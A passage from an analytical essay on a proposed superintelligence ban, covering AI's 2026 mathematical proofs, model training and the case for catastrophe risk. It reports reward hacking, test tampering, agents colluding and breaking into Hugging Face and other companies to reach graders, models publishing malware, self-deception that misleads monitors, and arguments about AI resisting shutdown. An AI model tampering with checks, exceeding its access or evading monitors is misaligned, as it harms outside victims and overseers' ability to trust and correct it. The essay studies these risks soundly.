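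A ban on development could prevent the upkeep that existing AI systems need. A screening system may need retraining when a hospital buys new mammography machines, and a driverless car has to be trained to drive in snow before it can work in Minneapolis. If the law counted such work as development, the benefits of existing systems would slowly shrink. Chatbots that gave wrong voting dates might keep giving them, and companies could not train better defences against attackers who already have open models. A sensible halt would need an exception for repairs, though a developer could then try to pass off a more capable model as a repaired one.

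A halt would also stop general models from improving, and their gains so far have been large. In Microsoft's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, got 46.4% of the hard cases right by itself, more than 30 points below GPT-5. A gain that large is no longer possible on that test because the best system now misses only 17% of cases. Treatment has much more room for improvement than diagnosis.

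A superintelligence ban would not affect AI that reads mammograms or drives cars, so the best-measured benefits of AI are little reason to oppose it. How much benefit would be lost depends on how far the ban's other rules extend to less capable systems. For as long as the American pause or the British precursor rules delayed successors to today's largest models, the lost benefits from general models would be nearly as large as under a full halt.

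The remaining loss from a superintelligence ban would be whatever only a superintelligence could do. General models have already proved famous theorems, and some forecasters expect later ones to cure most diseases or greatly lengthen human life. No trial can measure these benefits, because the systems that would provide them don't exist. No one knows whether curing Alzheimer's disease, for example, would take a superintelligence or only a specialized model with better data, which the ban would allow.

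## Whether AI's demonstrated power answers the objections

To support their hopes for future cures, opponents of a ban can point to AI's record. The argument from demonstrated power treats AI's proven abilities as reason enough to set objections to it aside. Its strongest form has five premises:

1. AI systems already solve problems that defeated the ablest people for decades, and each generation of systems solves more.
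2. People can turn this ability to problems that matter to everyone, such as disease and scarce energy.
3. They can also use it to counter the dangers AI creates, at least as fast as those dangers grow.
4. The gains from further development will therefore probably far exceed the harms.
5. A government should choose whichever policy has the best expected results.

Conclusion: governments should let development continue, whatever objections remain.

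Premise 5 is a form of consequentialism, the view that an act or policy is right or wrong only because of its results.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a well-known case for AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He called AI quite possibly "the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created", as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. He wanted the free market to decide AI's future, and discussed this view with Martin Casado, a partner at his firm, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). That October, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he wrote that letting people die when faster AI development would have saved them is "a form of murder".

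The writer Alex Epstein made a similar case in September 2026. He told the columnist John Stossel, in The Daily News' *Don't slow down AI innovation*, that AI's opponents deny its huge benefits, exaggerate its hazards and ignore the ways of solving them. In the same column, Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, said history shows that technology has been "a friend of humanity". Epstein's own examples are modest. He wants AI to take over teachers' grading and nurses' forms, which today's models can already handle and a superintelligence ban would still allow.

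### What AI proved in 2026

The clearest evidence of AI's power comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Thousands of AI agents worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

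Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had asked a single model to try about 4,000 open problems, and that it solved roughly one in ten, with each solution taking about three hours of computing on average. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of simple equations. Even if some choice of values would satisfy 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% is at least as hard as any problem in a large class called NP, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hardest problems in that class.

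That same week two computer scientists published faster methods for two standard problems, refuting conjectures about half a century old. A crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

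These results refute the claim that AI does not work. Nobody has to take a company's word for a proof that independent checkers have run. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can catch the mistakes. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, out of 722, all came from a group without Lean proofs, and the chatbots that misinformed American voters had no such check. Whether AI works still has to be judged separately for each job.

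Supporters of a superintelligence ban do not need to deny that AI is powerful. They fear that it will work too well, and there would be little reason to ban it if it didn't work.

### From ability to benefit

A proof, like a good test result, helps nobody until people use it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said in *Podcast about the Topic*, and in earlier blog posts, that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results.

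One of the two problems the Anthropic model helped with is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The old methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the new one takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, and the new method's overhead would probably add far more than that. OpenAI's model also found a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that take up much of the world's computing time. It could be valuable, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications either, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, although the proof confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming it was true.

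Aaronson thinks that people who harp on this misunderstand mathematical progress, and he expects some of the new ideas to prove useful once people understand them. He is probably right. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort in the uselessness of number theory. It is now used to protect online payments, though that use took decades to emerge.

The proofs make it more likely that later models will help cure diseases, since finding a cure also takes long chains of reasoning. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a computer checked the Riemann proof in a day, whereas doctors need years to find out whether a drug works in patients. In addition, the systems with the best-measured benefits, which read mammograms and drive cars, can't prove theorems.

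### The same power as a reason for alarm

Days after the Riemann announcement, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams took his post as an implicit response to the proof. Wang also wrote that AI could soon contribute more than anything else to progress in nearly every field. He drew both conclusions from the same trend, and they are consistent.

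Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that companies would build a superintelligence in the next twenty years, and that if they did, it would have an 80% chance of bringing great benefits and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Overall, that makes an 8% chance of the benefits and a 2% chance of the catastrophe. If the proofs of 2026 raised the 10% to 50%, these figures would become 40% and 10%. Both are five times higher, but the benefits are still four times as likely as the catastrophe. The proofs would therefore give people more reason to want superintelligence or more reason to ban it, depending on whether they already thought it a good bet.

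Evidence would support one side over the other only if it changed the 80% and the 20%. Proof that AI can protect people from AI would change both, which is why the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, doubts that premise. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, an online magazine, he wrote that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could attack computers. He quoted the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti mainly fears a later system that pursues its own objectives and can overpower a country's security forces.

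### When defence keeps up with attack

In July, Persuasion published a reply to Miotti that replaced "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in his argument. Its example was that if AI can help a terrorist design a virus, it can also help scientists design the vaccine. The objection is fair, since AI's power alone does not show whether it will destroy or save humanity. Miotti needs further reasons, and he offers some, chiefly that developers do not understand how their systems work.

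Defence also has to succeed more often than attack. If a defence stops each attack 99% of the time, it has only about a 37% chance of stopping 100 independent attacks. People can tolerate that risk when a failure means a stolen password, but not when a single failure could kill everyone.

The defence can also fall behind in making vaccines. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months, while the virus spread. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing, and a terrorist would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. But a vaccine has to be safe for billions of people, and an attacker has no such requirement to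 meet.

Defenders have a better chance with software. A company that builds an unusually capable model can hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while programmers use it to find and fix flaws. Copying the fixes to millions of machines then costs almost nothing. But AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them, so probably many organisations had not taken even basic precautions.

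Some damage to computer security is also beyond repair. Aaronson reported in October that AI companies had discreetly begun testing whether their internal models could break important encryption. If the companies find a weakness before criminals do, banks will have time to switch to stronger encryption. But switching can't protect messages that spies have already copied.

Premise 3 is weakest where the danger is a misaligned superintelligence. Unlike a vaccine, an AI guard could have aims of its own, and it might be misaligned like the system it is guarding against. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2022 essay that Aaronson's students discussed. According to a summary by one of the students, Tennyson Bardwell, on Aaronson's blog, Yudkowsky saw no clear reason why people would be better off with several powerful misaligned AIs than with one.

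Thierer's appeal to history does not help much here, because earlier technologies did not pursue aims of their own, and if one had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to record it.

### Wrongs and unequal shares

Some people object to how companies develop AI, regardless of the results. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster were right, the proof would be no less correct, but OpenAI would have wronged him.

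A consequentialist would call the copying wrong only if it did more harm than good. Most people don't judge acts only by their results, and wouldn't excuse a burglar because he invested the money wisely. A defender of OpenAI who used the theorem to answer Buckmaster would have to assume premise 5, which no theorem can establish.

Some complaints of this kind are unsound. A new group called the Association for Human Mathematics protested the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve an open problem, and that the protesters had not explained how holding back would serve the public. Aaronson has the stronger argument, because nobody owns an open problem. An objector has to name an actual wrong, such as taking someone's unpublished work or exposing people to a risk they never accepted.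 Even then, many people who reject consequentialism would let a great benefit outweigh a small wrong, but they would want to see the benefit first.

AI's proven ability doesn't settle who will gain from it. Anyone can read a published proof, but OpenAI owns the model that wrote it and decides who may use the model. The mathematicians who advise the company on its releases have said that free research depends on fair access to such tools and enough computing power to run them. Common Dreams warns that existing systems for surveillance and manipulation could add to the power of governments and corporations. It quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that superintelligence is not coming and that the risk lies in the people who control the software. The results of 2026 make her forecast harder to believe, but her worry about control doesn't depend on it and would be greater if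 superintelligence did arrive.

Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) adds that talk of powerful tools lets companies pass off their own decisions as the work of machines.

Andreessen's answer is to trust the market, and competition has made many inventions cheap. But cheap access is only part of what these critics want, since someone who can afford a chatbot still has no say in what its maker does with the next one.

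### The Fields medalists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, agree that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but still object to companies using such problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

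Solving a famous problem used to mean that someone had found a new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the argument until students could learn it. The medalists call solutions a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that a flood of answers will displace it. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

The companies seem to choose some problems for publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls mathematics "an unusual form of marketing" for both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Truthout, OpenAI spent $15–20 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved it. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that such races will use up good problems and lead researchers to keep promising ideas secret.

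The Riemann proof came ten weeks after the declaration and fits the medalists' description well. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge said he could not produce a readable account of it and that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". James Maynard, one of the signatories, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

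Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. He compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by GPS. But sailors only wanted to know where they were, while the medalists say that mathematicians want to understand. The comparison assumes that having the answer is enough, which the medalists dispute. The comparison works better for an engineer who needs a correct formula and doesn't care why it is correct.

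M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics. But he says universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for their output, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a fair criticism of universities, but it doesn't answer the complaint about credit.

People may also come to understand AI's results later. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. She found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she needed AI to read it. After studying it for about three weeks with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, she was giving talks that explained the proof's main idea. But OpenAI released 372 groups of results that day, and few will get that much attention from people who know the subject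 so well.

The medalists do not ask for a ban. They say AI could deepen mathematical understanding, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it. Aaronson has little patience with mathematicians who want AI kept away from their problems, but he wants the companies to do much more than treat mathematicians more courteously. He thinks they should pace AI's progress and work out how to align it, to prevent "a catastrophe for our whole civilization".

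## What performance does not show about how the systems work

Miotti complains that developers do not understand their own systems. Developers can build a system without understanding it because they write only the procedure that trains the model, and that procedure produces the rest.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. They give it a piece of text, such as "The capital of France is", and have it predict what comes next. The program runs the text through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At first, "Paris" might get a probability of 1 in 50,000.

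The computer then measures the error, usually as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the word that came next. The error is about 4.6 if *p* is 1% and 0.7 if *p* is 50%. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The program picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason along the way, because it is hard to predict the next line of a proof without following the proof.

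Nobody writes a rule about Paris or can point to the weight that holds the fact. Engineers can print out all of the model's billions of weights, but they can't tell from those numbers what the model will do.

A model at this stage only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may produce five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further with a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs the model's code and checks the results. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many of the tasks are long and require the model to run commands, read the results and choose what to do next, so the training turns a text predictor into an agent.

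### Reward for the wrong measure

A grader can reward only what it measures, which is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose a company trains models on 100 programming tasks and gives a point whenever a set of automatic tests passes. Ten of the tasks have no proper solution because someone made a mistake in writing them. If a model solves the other 90 and honestly reports that it couldn't solve these ten, it scores 90. If it instead edits the tests for the ten so that they pass, it scores 100, so training by reward favours cheating.

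The company then gives both models a final exam of 50 new tasks, all solvable, and both score 50. The exam shows that each model can program, but not whether it has learned to write working software or to make tests pass by any means. Those aims lead to the same behaviour until the model meets a task it cannot do properly and finds something to tamper with.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic searched the training records of five Claude models and found that in roughly 2–4% of attempts, the model's reasoning identified a rule and then justified not following it. For Claude Mythos 5, a later version of the model that Anthropic withheld in April, the most common justification was that the tests wouldn't check whether the rule had been followed.

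The rate did not rise as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that its rewards directly taught the habit. But its researchers also trained a version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks designed to encourage cheating. In a simplified simulation of a real attack, that version broke into an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

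The real attack took place in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private databases and code.

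Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the program that would score their work, or for access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' records.

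Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get round a check that they had inferred from a research paper. Most of the agents did not need to steal answers, because within hours of starting to exchange messages they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not submit those answers because they believed a grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI used no such grader, so submitting the answers would have earned them perfect scores.

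Agents often acknowledged that they were out of bounds. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the plan as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped it. But no agent tried to alert a human. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although their instructions did not ask them to help one another.

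The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motive. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, used AI for most of the reading, and did not have time to check carefully how the motives had been classified. OpenAI also excluded from their remit the question of how training had produced this behaviour. Even so, one investigator, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

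### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and reported three break-ins on 30 July. It found a fourth in August. In each case, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise around a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model searched for it, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the quit command was broken. It ended up in a stranger's system and read one person's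 private information.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public code library that programmers download from. Fifteen outside machines installed the software, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter its owner's live database.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It took a harsher view in September after a fuller investigation, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It found no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond finishing the exercise, and it did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. But it called the incidents serious and admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of anything so severe.

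### Whether set-up errors explain the incidents

Some security experts and analysts blame the people who set up the tests. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and later, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting. According to a critic whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic took a similar position in a letter to Congress, which said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back.

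The sceptics are right about how the models got out. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models also had orders to hack something, and were running without the safeguards used in public versions. However, the internet connection doesn't explain what the models did once they were out.

Anthropic tested this by replaying its records with details changed. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, researchers added evidence that the internet it had reached was real. The model wrote that its target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It abandoned its original plan every time only when the researchers added an explicit statement that it was connected to a live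 machine on the public internet.

The other models responded better to clear information. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission to attack. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a blunter message from the operator cut it to zero. The unreleased research model quit every time researchers offered it a penalty-free exit soon after it lost its target. Better instructions and a working exit would have prevented much of the harm, which supports the sceptics.

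They have more trouble explaining why different models behave so differently in the same exercise. Anthropic ran eight Claude models through a simulated hacking task that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The exact figures deserve caution, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that called the exercise fake were correct. But all the models faced the same set-up, so a flaw in it can't account for such a large gap between them.

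Part of the gap probably comes from a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that researchers had made impossible, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure, and another version without this practice. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake, and the model it chose was probably the less aligned of the two.

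In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Containment will also be of limited use as a remedy, because an agent that books travel or maintains a website needs internet access.

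### What researchers can read inside a model

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It was careless if it believed this, and deceiving itself or its operators if it did not. Such deception would be more worrying in a stronger system.

We can't settle the matter from the model's written reasoning, because models don't write down everything that affects their choices. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. When researchers paused a replay to ask about harm, in 13% of its answers the model admitted that it might be affecting real systems. The figure rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

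Interpretability researchers try to get past such answers by examining the numbers a model computes as it works. One of Anthropic's tools translates those numbers into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 wrote at 234 steps that its surroundings were simulated, but at 44 of those steps the tool's translation described them as real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the translation described a real one. A second tool measures how closely the internal numbers resemble those that usually come before a given word. It found slightly more signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when the model called its surroundings simulated, although the model wrote no such words.

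Nobody could have produced even these hints a few years earlier, but they fall far short of a full account of what the model is thinking. The translation tool sometimes produces false details, and the other tool gives only a score for a single word. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers, though these are also flawed, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. No tool could produce a list of Mythos 5's aims. Even with the full training records, Anthropic could not find the root cause of the model's biased reasoning.

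Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. Anthropic tested a monitor, built on another Claude model, that reads agents' records afterwards and looks for sabotage or unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that can halt an agent mid-task reliably caught the behaviour, so people can sometimes stop a model they don't understand, but they still have to anticipate what kind of behaviour to stop.

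### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

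The review was fairly light and was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

This conclusion counts against the argument from demonstrated power. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, every gain in relevant ability weakens the case that it is safe. A model that gets better at proving theorems isn't necessarily better at hacking, but developers of frontier models try to improve many abilities at once. Someone who cites the latest model's achievements as a reason to stop worrying is therefore citing evidence that the protection METR's reviewers mostly relied on is being lost.

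That protection may be shrinking quickly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

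More capable models need not be more dangerous if alignment improves fast enough. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. In a separate set of simulated tasks, it never tried to break out of its permitted environment, whereas Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. Supporters of further development can fairly cite these figures, which measure behavior as well as ability. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults behind its incidents. But it also says nobody yet knows how to make extremely powerful models robustly aligned, and it supports slowing frontier development to give safety research more time. Experts disagree widely about how likely a failure would be to end in catastrophe.

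### What people can check without understanding the model

People can often check a piece of work without understanding whoever made it, which gives opponents of a ban a good reply to the complaint about opacity. The groups that certified the Riemann proof did not need to know how Claude had found it, because Lean rejects a false step whoever wrote it. Even a deceptive model could do little to mislead mathematicians who had checked that the theorem in the file was the one they cared about.

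The same method works for some software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, and in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs, for a library for the RISC-V family of computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could try a million inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash.

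A proof guarantees only the property someone stated. A program proven never to crash might still send its user's passwords to a thief. The RISC-V proof does not cover larger inputs, or programs that run several threads at once. But an engineer can read those limits in advance and decide whether the guarantee is good enough.

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it helped and blood tests let them keep the dose safe. This is a good comparison for a narrow system such as the Swedish mammogram reader. Its trial counted cancers and false alarms, and those counts remain valid even if nobody can explain how the software spotted a tumour.

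Trials are much less suited to a general agent than to a drug like lithium, because a model can look for signs that it is being tested and act differently. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when it had written that its surroundings were fake. Another model might do the reverse and behave well only when it suspected a test, and Anthropic expects this problem to grow as models improve. Doctors can also apply a trial's results to patients who resemble those in the trial, whereas an agent may meet a situation that no tester imagined. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution.

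When an AI agent does open-ended work, there is often no finished product to inspect before its actions take effect. If a company lets an agent run its computers for a day, nobody can list in advance everything the agent must not do. The public library removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour, but by then 15 machines had installed it. Checking afterwards is also difficult, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Its second search covered about 481 million records, from which a filter picked 9.2 million for Claude to review.

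Wijk and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents to read the records, and the agents made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

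A company could avoid much of this by keeping its model off the internet and accepting only work that passes a proof checker. Mathematicians and some programmers would still find such a model very useful. Most customers would not, because they want AI to answer email, advise patients and manage projects, and nobody knows how to specify a correct result for these tasks in a form a computer can check.

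## Estimating the chance of catastrophe

METR's reviewers could examine evidence about models that existed. No superintelligence exists yet, so estimates of how dangerous one would be depend on argument and judgement. People call such an estimate their P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that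 executives who sounded measured in the press were afraid in private. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he thought slowing the race might take formal agreements between laboratories or a temporary ban on some advances.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one.

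The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon combined the two statements, attributing to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic a forecast of more than 10% by 2030. The date came from Coxon and the percentage from Hubinger, whose figure was for a period ending around 2036.

Coxon's account is good evidence of what his colleagues believe. He gave up his job to give it, so marketing is an unlikely motive. It is weaker evidence that his colleagues are right, because training language models doesn't teach anyone how a pandemic spreads or how an army defends itself. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this complaint about insiders generally. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

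People quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate most often, usually as 10–20%, the range Business Today gives. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a recent BBC interview but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In April 2024 he had said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. His figures vary so much that the difference between 10% and 20% is not very meaningful.

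### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a very high figure. The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has six steps:

1. Unless someone stops them, companies will eventually build AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.
2. This AI will pursue goals persistently, because training rewards systems that keep going until they succeed.
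3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended, because training selects for behaviour and doesn't control the drives behind it.
4. Almost any goal will give it reason to resist being switched off or altered, and to take resources that people need.
5. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win.
6. Developers can't learn to prevent this by trial and error, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to win.

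Conclusion: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The third step relies on a comparison with evolution, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. Early humans who liked sweet food got more energy and were more likely to survive. Their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness, not a desire for calories, so they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might discover, once it had enough power, that drugging them worked better than helping them.

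For the fifth step, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stockfish, a chess program. We can predict that it will beat a human champion without being able to predict its moves. The comparison explains why they don't feel obliged to say how an AI would kill people. The comparison is weaker as evidence, because Stockfish has a long record of beating people at a game with fixed rules, while a superintelligence has no record.

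*The Problem* says MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. To get 90% from six steps, someone has to be just over 98% sure of each, on average. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the steps support one another, because a system clever enough to outthink everyone would probably also be persistent and hard to beat. Even so, a reasonable doubt about any single step lowers the overall probability.

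### Which steps the critics reject

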